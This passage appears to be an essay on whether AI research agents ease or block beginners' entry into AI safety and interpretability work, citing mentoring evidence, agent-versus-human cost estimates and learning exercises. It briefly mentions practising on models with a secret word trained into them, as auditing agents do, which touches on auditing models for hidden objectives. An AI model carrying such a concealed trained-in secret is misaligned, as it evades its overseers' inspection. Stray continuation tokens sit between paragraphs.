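Nanda says that language models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices. This could help or hurt newcomers, because a model that knows more than a beginner can teach her but can also do work she might have been paid to do.

The evidence that agents make entry easier comes from learners and their mentors. Nanda's scholars improved as the models did. ARENA participants' estimates of how long they would need to learn interpretability on their own have fallen, which may also reflect better AI tutors. Neither observation comes from a controlled comparison. Nobody seems to have given one group of beginners an AI assistant, withheld it from another, and later tested both without it.

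Such a test would matter because a learner can finish an exercise without learning from it, which is why Nanda wants people working through ARENA to type the code themselves. Researchers learn to recognise bad plots partly by making them, and an agent that fixes each bug before the learner sees it removes that practice.

The argument that agents remove beginners' work is mostly about cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the computing for experiments, compared with $150 for the human researchers in their study. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, which comes to $128 for a team of five, while a researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. The researchers averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety, so beginners would probably have done no better. Several of the trials also resemble a beginner's first projects.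 Nanda suggests practising on models with a secret word trained into them, which is close to what the auditing agents do.

None of this shows that employers have hired fewer beginners, though those MATS interviewed expect a shift towards more independent researchers. Wen and colleagues argue that alignment research has many more promising directions than people to pursue them, in which case agents could add to the total amount of research without displacing anyone. Even so, a newcomer who can only run experiments that someone else has specified is competing with agents on the work they do most cheaply.

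A beginner's practice projects are safer than junior jobs because they are meant to teach her and don't have to produce new results. She can also practise on the agents' mistakes. Khan and colleagues have released their small transformers with the correct explanations, so she could decide whether she believes an agent's explanation, run one intervention, and look up the answer. She would get feedback within an hour on spotting wrong explanations, a skill that normally takes far longer to learn. She would also need to practise on real models, since Gemini's success on the small ones didn't carry over to them.
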